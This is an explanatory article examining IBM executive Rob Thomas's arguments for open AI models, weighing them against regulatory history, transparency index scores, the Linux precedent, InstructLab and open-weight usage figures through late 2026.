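# Rob Thomas's public case for open models and open innovation in AI

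## Who is Rob Thomas, and how did his case for open AI develop?

Rob Thomas is an American business executive who runs IBM's software business and serves as the company's chief commercial officer. Since 2024 he has publicly argued that companies should develop AI in the open, so that outsiders can examine their models and help improve them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access as a service. Thomas argues that this leaves too much power with a few firms, that open systems will prevail in AI as they did in much of the software industry, and that wide scrutiny makes software more secure.

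Thomas studied economics at Vanderbilt University and joined IBM's consulting arm in 1999. He later worked in microelectronics and spent several years in Tokyo, according to Fortune's *Rob Thomas*. In 2007 he moved to the software business, where his work on databases and analytics included investing in open source, according to the podcast Modern CTO. Channel Futures (2023) reported that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, promoted him to chief commercial officer in January 2023. Vanderbilt University's *Rob Thomas* says the job makes him responsible for IBM's worldwide revenue and profit, in addition to its software development. He is therefore responsible for selling IBM's version of the open AI he advocates. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Robert Thomas* still listed him in both roles in October 2026.

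Before his 2025 book on AI, Thomas wrote *Big Data Revolution*, *The End of Tech Companies* and *The AI Ladder*, all for business readers. He also has a newsletter on leadership, *The Mentor*. In Fortune's *IBM's Rob Thomas on why companies fail at innovation* (2025), he said that he has no speech writer and likes to write everything himself, though he now asks AI to suggest a structure for his speeches. That is some reason to read what appears under his name as his own view, even where IBM published it.

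### What can be open in an AI model

The original meaning of open source, which applies to ordinary software, is fairly simple. Programmers write source code, and anyone who has that code and a suitable licence can read how the program works, change it and share the changed version.

A language model has more parts, including the code that trains it and the code that runs it. The training data is the text the model learns from, often trillions of words. The weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Unlike a file of source code, a file of weights contains only billions of numbers, with no explanation of them. Finally, the licence sets the legal terms on which other people may use whatever the developer releases.

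A developer can release some of these parts and withhold the rest. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through a service. If anyone can download the weights, it is an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes the data and the training code. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that IBM signed as a company, describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task or to change its behaviour. But the weights alone are not enough to show what the model learned from or to rebuild it.

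People in the industry, including some within IBM, disagree about how much of this a developer must release before "open source" is a fair description. In TFiR's *The Search for the Linux of AI*, Steve Watt of Red Hat, the open-source software company that IBM owns, defines open source AI as open weights surrounded by open-source software. His short definition does not mention training data. David Cox, who leads work on AI models at IBM Research, is stricter. In *Open Source Wins*, he complains of "so-called open models" whose developers disclosed nothing about their training data and capped the revenue that users could earn.

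In June 2024, Thomas defined open source as freely available code that anyone can see and contribute to. This definition fits Linux, the free operating system, well, but it fits a language model less well, because the code is seldom the part people most want and outsiders cannot easily contribute to a model's weights the way a programmer sends a correction to Linux. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that approves open-source licences, published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself, which some open-source advocates criticised as too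 lenient.

The Open Source Initiative's definition covers what a recipient may do with a system and what the recipient needs in order to do it, while Thomas's stresses participation. The developers of SQLite, a database that runs on most of the world's phones, give away all of its code but do not accept outside contributions, so it meets the Initiative's standard but not the second half of Thomas's. A company could also publish a model's weights under a generous licence, keep the training data and training code to itself, and describe the result as open source without obviously contradicting Thomas.

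### From customer choice to the question of power

In his early remarks on openness, Thomas used "open" to describe IBM's attitude to its customers, who could choose models other than IBM's own. In May 2023, at its annual Think conference, IBM announced watsonx, a platform on which companies can train, adapt and run AI models. In an interview there for Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider at IBM Think* (2023), Thomas said that chief executives were convinced AI mattered but unsure what to do about it. He said IBM had its own models to offer, "but we also want to be open with clients", who could build their own models or work with open-source ones.

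Darío Gil, then IBM's director of research, appeared alongside Thomas in that interview and made the more political remark. He called it a myth that one or two companies would own a "magic model" that everybody used, and added that "one model will not rule them all". His reasons were mostly practical. He said IBM's model for writing automation code was 35 times smaller than the equivalent Copilot model and performed better. Thomas later argued along similar lines, but in 2023 he spoke only of choice.

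On 5 December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that promotes open AI. It was IBM's largest public gesture for openness that year, but Thomas was not the company's main spokesman for it either. Krishna supplied IBM's statement for the announcement, and Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, explained the venture to the press. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. The founding members listed in the AI Alliance announcement include chip makers such as AMD and Intel, as well as CERN, NASA and more than a dozen universities. The alliance's plans include shared safety benchmarks, open models in many languages and material to inform policymakers.

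When Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, asked how the Alliance defined "open", Raghavan said it did not yet have a view and wanted a working group to form one, perhaps with graded levels of openness. Lazzaro noted that this suited Meta. Some researchers had called Meta's claim that its Llama 2 model was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the Alliance's founding members.

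IBM's case for open AI grew stronger at Think in May 2024, when the company released a group of its Granite language models, with between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters (weights), under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and resell the material, provided they keep the notices and mark their changes. According to VentureBeat (2024), IBM claimed that only Granite and the models of the French company Mistral combined high performance with a genuine open-source licence. At a press round table, Krishna again argued the case, accusing other vendors of "using the term open just for marketing purposes", while Thomas talked about products. Thomas came closest to discussing openness when he spoke about vector databases, which help a model look up a company's documents. He said that there were hundreds of them, that IBM had connected its platform to many, and that "we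 don't feel like we need to own that capability".

Thomas's argument changed in June 2024, when he appeared with the writer Malcolm Gladwell on *Smart Talks with IBM*, a podcast that IBM pays for, and gave the definition of open source quoted above. Using an analogy to the American railroads, he presented openness as a matter of who holds power and argued that a technology this important should not belong to a handful of companies. A year earlier he had presented openness as something IBM offered its customers, but now he was arguing that society needed it. The setting calls for some caution, since a host on a sponsored show has little reason to press a guest on whether IBM's interest and society's are the same.

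Thomas was still making the commercial argument in October 2024, when IBM released Granite 3.0, with main models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, again under Apache 2.0. He called this "the most permissive license for enterprises and partners to create value on top", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *IBM releases new Granite foundation models under 'permissive' Apache license* (2024). Taken literally, that is an overstatement, because the MIT licence, for one, imposes fewer conditions on users. But unlike the MIT licence, Apache 2.0 explicitly grants patent rights, which company lawyers like, and Thomas may have had that in mind when he said "for enterprises". IBM also published a technical report documenting the training datasets and how it had filtered them, so it disclosed much more about its data than the developers whom Cox criticised.

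Thomas argued that the licence matters because it changes how quickly businesses can adopt AI. In Fierce Network's *IBM's new generation of models carves a path for open-source AI*, he said a permissive licence "enables contribution, enables community, and ultimately, enables wide distribution". He put IBM's generative AI business at $2 billion and partly credited "our differentiated play around open source". Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, was more reserved in the same article. He thought IBM's success would depend on whether developers chose to build on Granite and whether the company could keep an open ecosystem and still make a profit.

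### Adoption, community and the 2025 book

In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Thomas combined the customer's interest with the community's. He said in Futurum Group's *IBM's Rob Thomas on Generative AI, LLMs* that open source draws support from people at any skill level, which makes it easier to get started, and that it "prevents lock-in", meaning dependence on one supplier that is costly to leave. His greatest hope for the incoming Trump administration was "less regulation". The worry in his June 2024 argument, that a few companies could control the technology, could lead someone to ask the government to restrain them, but Thomas looks to the market for a remedy.

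*AI Value Creators* (Thomas, Zikopoulos and Soule, 2025), published that April, is addressed to managers who want to build with AI instead of just using a chatbot. Paul Zikopoulos is an IBM vice president for skills and AI, and Kate Soule leads technical product management for Granite. The third of five tips in the first chapter is "One Model Will Not Rule Them All, So Make a Bet on Community". The first half is Gil's line from 2023, which had become an official slogan and is also the title of a later chapter on small models. The second half turns the line into advice about openness, since a company that expects many models to matter has reason to back the community that produces them.

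The book is joint work, so any given sentence may not be Thomas's own. It is also less independent than the publisher's name on the cover suggests, because Thomas and colleagues wrote it as part of a collaboration between IBM and the publisher, O'Reilly. O'Reilly points readers to a statement of editorial independence, and IBM offers the full text to people who register on its website. Gladwell wrote a line of praise that appears in the opening pages.

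Thomas does not always raise openness in interviews. In Futurum Group's *Delivering on the AI Promise* (2025), an interview at Think that May, he mentioned IBM's open-source models only in passing. He spent longer on watsonx Orchestrate, which can send one query to Granite and the next to a model from Meta or Mistral. This makes the customer choice from his 2023 case a feature that customers can buy. He also rejected the idea that AI would lead to doomsday, saying "yes there can be bad uses, there always has been", but that technology had always moved humanity forward. His long conversation with Fortune that October covered leadership, reading and productivity, but not open source.

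### Openness as a requirement

Thomas returned to the subject in response to a rival's model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, at first only to selected defenders. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a level few human experts match. On 9 April IBM issued Thomas's essay *Open Source, After Mythos* as a press release. Thomas (2026) argues that closed development can work while a technology is a product, but that once other systems depend on it, scrutiny protects it better than concealment. He writes that AI is reaching that point now, and so openness "is no longer a debate. It is a design requirement."

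This is the most ambitious version of his case, but in one respect the most modest, because he concedes that closed systems move fast and that restricting access to a powerful model is "an understandable instinct". He still warns against leaving the understanding of such models to a small number of companies, but he now uses this earlier concern about power to support an argument about security. He also keeps the business argument, claiming that open foundations move value to the products built on them.

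Thomas does not say in the essay which parts of a model have to be open. He does not use the words "weights", "training data" or "licence", or ask Anthropic to release anything in particular. He writes of letting more people "inspect" critical technologies, "challenge them, and improve them". Publishing the weights would be one way to do that. Giving outside researchers supervised access to a closed model would also let them inspect and challenge it, though perhaps not improve it. Thomas was also vague in 2024, but that mattered less when the models in question were small ones for summarising documents. When a model can break into computer systems, the dispute is mostly about whether "open" means that anyone may download it.

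The timing also suited IBM. In May 2026, IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment to finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software, sold by subscription. Krishna spoke for IBM at the time. When the service went on sale in July, IBM (2026) quoted Thomas on the scale of the work, with engineers and AI tools working around the clock to protect "the open source software the world's enterprises run ...". He was talking about ordinary software, so the statement should not be counted as a further argument for open models. One of the two Lightwell offerings lets approved organisations report vulnerabilities and request fixes under an embargo. Such temporary secrecy is normal in open-source security, but it does suggest that IBM sees a place for restricted access when it handles dangerous knowledge itself.

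Each turn in Thomas's argument closely matched something IBM was selling: a platform for many models in 2023, openly licensed models in 2024, and security for open-source code in 2026. This does not make the argument wrong. IBM may well have chosen its products because its executives believed the argument, and the company had already backed Linux for more than twenty years. But his statements show what IBM's commercial leadership found worth saying at each point, and the claims themselves need independent support.

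His optimism is probably the most constant thing in the record. It predates the essay and does not depend on openness. At an investors' summit on 15 October 2026, according to *Robert Thomas*, he named fear as the main obstacle to AI in business and criticised software companies that present their own products as dangerous. "I think scaring the customers is a bad idea," he said, though he accepted that the right safeguards should be in place.

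## Why does he say a few companies must not control AI?

On the podcast with Malcolm Gladwell in June 2024, Thomas argued that a handful of companies hold the technology and lobby in Washington, that officials write the rules around them, and that everyone else is trapped. His remedy is open source, because everybody can see it.

Others had argued this before him. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, accused the closed developers of "a classic regulatory capture approach". Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it was set up to restrain. Padilla compared the fears they were raising about open-source AI to Microsoft's earlier opposition to free programs that competed with Windows and Office. Yann LeCun, then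 Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of "massive corporate lobbying" by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But O'Brien also pointed out that companies on both sides, including IBM, were lobbying for rules that would suit them.

It is fairly clear that a few companies make the strongest models and that they lobby. Thomas's claim that officials will end up serving these companies is a prediction, which he supported with a story about American railroads.

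### The railroads and their regulator

Thomas says that the government created the Interstate Commerce Commission in the early 1900s to protect farmers from the railroads, and that the railroads then took it over.

Thomas gives the wrong date. Congress created the commission in February 1887, which made the railroads the first industry subject to federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. He may have been thinking of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which gave the commission power to set maximum rates. He is more accurate about the farmers. Western farmers led the campaign for regulation, and their main objection was that railroads charged some customers and towns more than others for similar service.

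There is also good evidence that the early commission was useful to the railroads. It could not enforce its own rulings and had to sue in federal court when a company refused to comply. The University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* adds that in its first few years it mostly ruled for the railroads, and that it approved many exemptions from the ban on charging more for a short journey than a long one. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became Attorney General, explained the attraction in a letter to the president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. The commission could be "of great use to the railroads", Olney wrote, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. (The letter usually carries the date December 1892, though The New York Review of Books gives 1894.)

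The letter is probably the best single document supporting Thomas's story, but Olney wrote it to talk the railroad's president out of lobbying to abolish the commission. So at least one large railroad did not yet think it had captured its regulator.

Scholars have argued about this for decades. Gabriel Kolko, a historian of the New Left, claimed in the 1960s that the railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start to protect themselves from competition. If so, they had no need to take over the commission. MasterResource, a free-market blog sympathetic to Kolko's general thesis, concedes that his railroad book did not fully explain how the commission came about or why it acted as it did. In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned the idea into a general theory, writing that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George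 J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify the article with it.

ProMarket (2021) usefully corrects Stigler by separating the creation of a regulator from its later conduct. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist being given a regulator. Once it exists, the regulator will listen to them, but also to any other group organised well enough to apply political pressure.

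That fits the commission's record after 1900 better than a simple takeover does. Giocoli (2015) attributes the Hepburn Act to public pressure for tighter control, and most economists who joined the debate favored regulation. Congress strengthened the commission again in 1910, and the following year the commission refused the general rate increases the railroads had requested. Thomas sets his story in the early 1900s, when the case for capture is about at its weakest. It is stronger for later decades, when the commission also regulated trucking and could shield established carriers from new competitors.

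The analogy still supports the weaker claim that a new regulator may rely on the industry it oversees, and that the industry will try to take advantage of that. This is a reasonable worry about AI because AI companies employ most of the people who understand the strongest models. But the farmers' position improved when Congress gave the commission more power, so the case is an odd precedent to cite in favor of less regulation.

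Governments also have not so far written the rules that Padilla and LeCun feared. In late 2023, President Biden's executive order called for further study of models with widely available weights, and European negotiators were discussing an exemption for some open-source components. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Closed developers may still get rules that suit them, although open developers also have lobbyists.

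### From capture to lock-in

Even if Thomas is right about regulatory capture, it is not obvious how open source would fix it. Publishing a model does not reveal what its developer's lobbyists tell a senator. Open source would have to help indirectly, by making good models available to anyone, so that a rule favouring three or four companies does less harm because people can go elsewhere. That only works while open release stays legal, and a captured regulator could restrict it. Thomas's remedy therefore depends on winning some of the political fights that he expects ordinary people to lose.

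His commercial case at Davos in January 2025 avoids this problem. He argued that open source prevents lock-in and makes AI easier to adopt. He told Futurum Group that many companies fear being "forever stuck" with the one large language model they commit to. In this argument, lock-in harms business customers instead of the public, and those customers can escape it without help from the federal government.

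A company that builds on a closed model does become locked in, because it writes its instructions for that model, connects its data to the developer's service and trains its staff to use it. The developer can then raise the price or withdraw the model. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* describes how a company that controls both a model and the products around it can make customers more dependent on its infrastructure. The article also gives the best defence of closed development, which is that companies have less reason to spend heavily on a model if rivals can easily copy it.

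"Prevents" is too strong, though. A customer who has downloaded the weights can keep the model for good, but switching to a different one still means rewriting instructions and repeating tests. Customers can also become locked in to the platform on which they run these models, such as the one IBM sells.

In the same interview, Thomas hoped for less regulation because he wanted a business-friendly environment in which companies could grow, create jobs and "do M&A", meaning buy other companies. He gave this as his reason, rather than the risk of an industry capturing its regulators, as with the railroads. He was talking about the whole economy and not about AI in particular. Still, easier mergers usually help large companies get larger, and he did not explain how that fits with his worry about a handful of companies controlling AI.

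### Does open release spread power?

In 2024 Thomas guessed that five to ten companies can train models, which is too low for small models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters at about $10 million, only $2 million of it for the final run of the main training stage. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave a figure of $7 million to $8 million for its models. Many companies could afford that, and Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers for their study. Thomas's guess makes more sense for the largest models, which need far more computing power.

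If he is roughly right about those, publishing the weights does not change who can make the next model. This is the central objection of David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West in *Open (for Business)* (2023). They accept that a few AI systems are fully open, with published code, data and documentation that others may reuse and extend. But they argue that a few large companies still control the resources needed to build a large system from scratch or run one for many users. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who led IBM's Linux initiative in the early 2000s, quotes their argument that openness alone does not "ensure democratic access to or meaningful competition in AI". He found the paper "quite helpful" for judging how far the promises of open-source software carry over to AI.

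They also reverse Thomas's point about lobbying, arguing that companies use the language of openness to strengthen their own position while governments are deciding what to regulate. An open-weight release gives users a model, but someone else still owns most of the infrastructure it depends on.

Open weights are still useful, however. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* points out that several providers host open-weight models, so users do not need their own expensive hardware and can move the same model to another host if the first one raises its prices. Researchers can also keep a copy and rerun it years later, although an exact repeat may also depend on the software and hardware. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside the developer can rerun it.

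This also has a political side. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* notes that some closed developers block users in certain countries. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek on their own machines. These models range from 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to 671 billion, which requires a costly server. A hospital that runs one of the smaller versions does not need permission from DeepSeek or anyone else to keep using it.

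So open release does much more to limit what a developer can do to its existing users than to increase the number of developers. Thomas's argument is convincing on the first point, which matters most to IBM's customers. But his 2024 claim was about who controls the technology, and that includes deciding what the next generation of models can do and whether to publish them. Companies can change their minds about publishing. Mistral, which IBM had praised in 2024 for its open licences, did not release the weights of its Medium 3 model a year later. People who had downloaded Mistral's earlier models could keep using them, but they could not make the company publish the new one.

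### Does open release bring transparency?

Thomas trusted open source because everybody can see it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023, is the most systematic evidence on how much people can actually see. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers the leading model of each of 13 companies and awards one point for each of 100 pieces of information the company makes public. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Publishing the weights earns just one point, so the index is a fair test of whether companies that are open about weights are also open about everything else.

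Seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six companies from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
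| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 |
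| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. IBM earned every point for what went into the model. It was the only company to release code that lets outsiders both train and run its model, and the only one to name the sources of its licensed data. Thomas can fairly say that IBM does what he recommends.

The other open developers' scores support his case much less. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones 35, but without IBM the open average drops to 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were among the best known in the world, all scored below OpenAI. Meta had scored 60 a year earlier, according to Stanford University (2025), although some of the fall may be due to the researchers making several of the criteria stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that openness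 correlates with transparency but does not guarantee it.

A company's type of customer seems to matter more than whether it releases its weights. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses building products on a model want to know what data went into it because they take on some of its risks. Writing its own report also seems to help a company, since the seven that did so averaged 54 and the other six averaged 25. IBM and AI21 Labs are in the higher-scoring group in every comparison, so 13 companies are too few to separate these explanations. But IBM's score may have as much to do with selling to banks and insurers as with releasing its weights.

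This kind of transparency is also not quite what Thomas meant. Writer publishes far more about its model than DeepSeek does, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust because they cannot download the model and test it. They can test DeepSeek's model as much as they like, but that does not tell them what it was trained on. Everybody can see the whole of a model only when its developer provides both a downloadable model and detailed information about it, and few do. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

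## Will open models win as Linux did?

On the podcast with Malcolm Gladwell in June 2024, Thomas also predicted that "open source will win for AI". He could have meant that open models will displace closed ones, or that they ought to. He seems to believe both, but the two claims need different evidence. Usage figures for models can test the forecast, but they can't show that an open victory would be good, since bad technologies sometimes sell well. His arguments about power and security are reasons why open models ought to win, and in his April 2026 essay he also gave a reason to expect that they will.

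### From product to infrastructure

Thomas argues that a technology starts as a product, becomes a platform when other companies build on it, and turns into infrastructure when institutions and markets depend on it. By that stage, he says, no single company can anticipate every failure or every customer's needs, so closed development becomes harder to defend. Shared foundations take over, and companies compete on what they build above them, which he lists as "implementation, reliability, orchestration, trust, and domain expertise" (orchestration means getting several models and programs to work together on a task). He cites operating systems, cloud infrastructure and developer tools as precedents.

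The precedents are real but more mixed than Thomas suggests. Linux runs most of the world's servers, but Windows still runs most desktop computers and Apple keeps the iPhone's operating system closed. All three systems are infrastructure in the ordinary sense. Cloud computing is built on open software: Linux and Kubernetes, a program for managing applications across many machines. Most customers rent both from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose own services are closed. Value did move to the services built on top of the open software, but much of it went to those three companies.

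Developer tools can also become less open. In 2023 HashiCorp replaced the open-source licence for Terraform, its popular tool for setting up cloud servers, with one that restricts competitors. Other developers continued the last open version as OpenTofu. IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in 2025. The sequence Thomas describes therefore happens often, but his essay does not explain why it happened with servers and not with phones.

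### How Linux won

Krishna made the comparison with Linux explicit. In May 2024, IBM (2024) quoted him as wanting to do with AI "what was successfully done with Linux and OpenShift". OpenShift is Red Hat's platform for running applications. Cox finds the parallels "eerie". He compares developers who release partly open models to Microsoft, which he says gave away copies of Windows in developing markets to keep Linux out.

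Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. Anyone with a personal computer could work on it, and thousands of people did. Copies cost almost nothing, so Linux undercut the commercial versions of Unix that manufacturers sold with expensive machines. Red Hat and others then charged businesses for testing, updates and support. Hardware companies, including IBM, paid their own engineers to improve Linux because sharing the cost of one operating system was cheaper than each writing their own.

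Like Linux, open models cost almost nothing to copy, since anyone can download the weights. But running a large model can be expensive. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge. Companies already sell paid support for open models, as they do for Linux.

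The comparison is weakest on contribution. A programmer can fix a bug in Linux on a laptop in an evening. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it labels this figure speculative. Volunteers could not do that with spare computers. But following the leader takes much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities less than six months later.

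Whoever pays for that training can keep the results private, as Mistral did with Medium 3. Linux contributors can't do this with versions they distribute, because the licence requires them to publish the modified code. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through a service, although Meta had founded the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the larger ones, including Qwen3-Max, private.

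### InstructLab and the problem of merging

Even a contributor with plenty of computing power would have trouble improving someone else's model. A change to Linux is a few lines of text that a maintainer can read, test and accept, and changes to different parts of the program usually fit together. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, which a maintainer cannot review by reading. If one group fine-tunes a model for law and another for medicine, averaging the two sets of weights may not produce a model that is good at both. In practice people make their own versions, and the improvements rarely return to the original.

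IBM and Red Hat launched InstructLab in 2024 to try to solve this. Red Hat (2024) described copying and retraining a model as slow and expensive, and proposed regularly building new versions of a shared model from community contributions. IBM promised "constant incremental contributions", as in ordinary open-source software.

The project aimed to merge training material instead of weights. It kept a taxonomy, a branching list of knowledge and skills. To teach the model more about, say, insurance claims, a contributor would write a few examples or supply a document and add them to the right branch. Others could review that text much as they would code. A larger "teacher" model then used the examples to generate a lot of synthetic training data, and the developers trained the shared model on it. Contributors could try a rough version of the process on a laptop, but the full retraining needed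 many specialised chips, which Red Hat said IBM donated and maintained. Cox, who presented the project at a conference in July 2024, said the team could complete an update in a day, according to VentureBeat.

InstructLab had a reasonable answer to the merging problem, but it depended on one company to pay for each new build. It attracted some interest, and GitHub users made about 1,300 copies of the taxonomy, normally the first step in proposing a change. But in September 2025 InstructLab announced that it would split into separate components and become mainly a toolkit for tuning models. By June 2026 the maintainers had archived both the core program and the taxonomy, so people could still read them but no longer contribute. Some of the technology continues in Red Hat's tools for generating data and training models.

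The reason stated in the announcement was easier maintenance, which does not show that the idea failed technically. But the part most like Linux, a shared model that anyone could help improve, did not survive. The remaining part helps a company adapt a model for itself.

Cox had already complained at the 2024 conference that open language models lacked the habits of open-source projects, such as frequent updates, structured releases, regular security fixes and community contributions. He said some developers gave users "a sort of bag of numbers" without explaining how they had produced it, and some never updated a model after releasing it. The complaint about updates is weaker now, at least for the leading developers. Moonshot AI released new versions of Kimi in November 2025 and in January and April 2026. But Moonshot controlled the releases and their timing, and users could do little except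 wait for the next one.

### Where the contest stands in late 2026

If winning means having the most capable model, open developers have not won, although they are much closer than in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's open-weight Llama 2 an average of 39.9 on four benchmarks from that period, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap has been more stable since 2024. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

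On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out unreleased models, so the real gap is probably larger.

The gap also depends on the task. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a contest where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that they will not keep up in every area.

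A three-month delay would have mattered little to Linux, because what people needed from an operating system changed slowly. AI changes much faster, and how much the delay matters depends on the customer. A company that wants to summarise invoices can use last year's model and choose the cheapest. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, which is good evidence for Thomas's claim that value leaves the foundation. But a company that wants the best available programmer or researcher will keep paying for the newest model, which has usually been closed.

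Open models look stronger if winning means handling the most work. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models, measures their use in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. According to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December show that one DeepSeek model handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, more than the rest of the top ten combined. Anthropic and OpenAI had one model each on the list. This is a recent change, since *State of AI* (2026), a study of the same service, found that closed models averaged about 70% of tokens in 2025.

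Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes, however, that OpenRouter's figures leave out consumer apps, models that companies run on their own machines, and everything that developers sell directly. Closed developers sell a great deal directly, so their share is probably higher than OpenRouter's figures suggest. But Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* also reports a shift on a similar service run by the company Vercel, where open weights went from 28.4% of tokens to 62% between 24 June and 22 August 2026. A year earlier, Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, had put open models at only 13% of business AI workloads, down from 19%.

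If winning means earning the most, spending on OpenRouter favours closed developers, at least for difficult work. Writing software was the largest category of spending there in November, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). The closed Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent in that category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. These figures also suggest that less value has moved up the stack so far than Thomas expects, because customers are still paying a premium for the model itself.

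Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, while 79% used open ones and 71% used closed ones. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, where customers depend on the result. Mozilla attributes this gap more to a lack of good tools than to a lack of ability. Red Hat solved that sort of problem for Linux, and IBM would like to solve it for AI.

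### Who is winning among open developers?

The open models that people use most are largely Chinese, though Thomas talks about open source as though it were one side in the contest. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million. Chinese models were also the starting point for 70% of the new fine-tuned versions published in February 2026.

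Downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. But research papers show a similar pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family. It warns against treating the rise of open weights as a general movement towards open science, since researchers have mostly moved to a few Chinese model families.

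This would still count as a win for open source under Thomas's definition, but perhaps not the one IBM's customers had in mind. Cox says the United States and China do not trust each other's models. He proposes that developers disclose their training data so that everyone can check it, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed little. Some American banks and government agencies may therefore refuse to use the most popular open models, which would leave more room for Granite, Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron.

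### What IBM stands to gain

IBM invested $34 billion in open software by buying Red Hat in 2019, before most people had heard of language models. It sells much of what Thomas expects to become valuable, including consulting, security and software for managing models. In April 2026, IBM reported more than $1.5 billion of business from AI platforms, agents, assistants and orchestration (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*).

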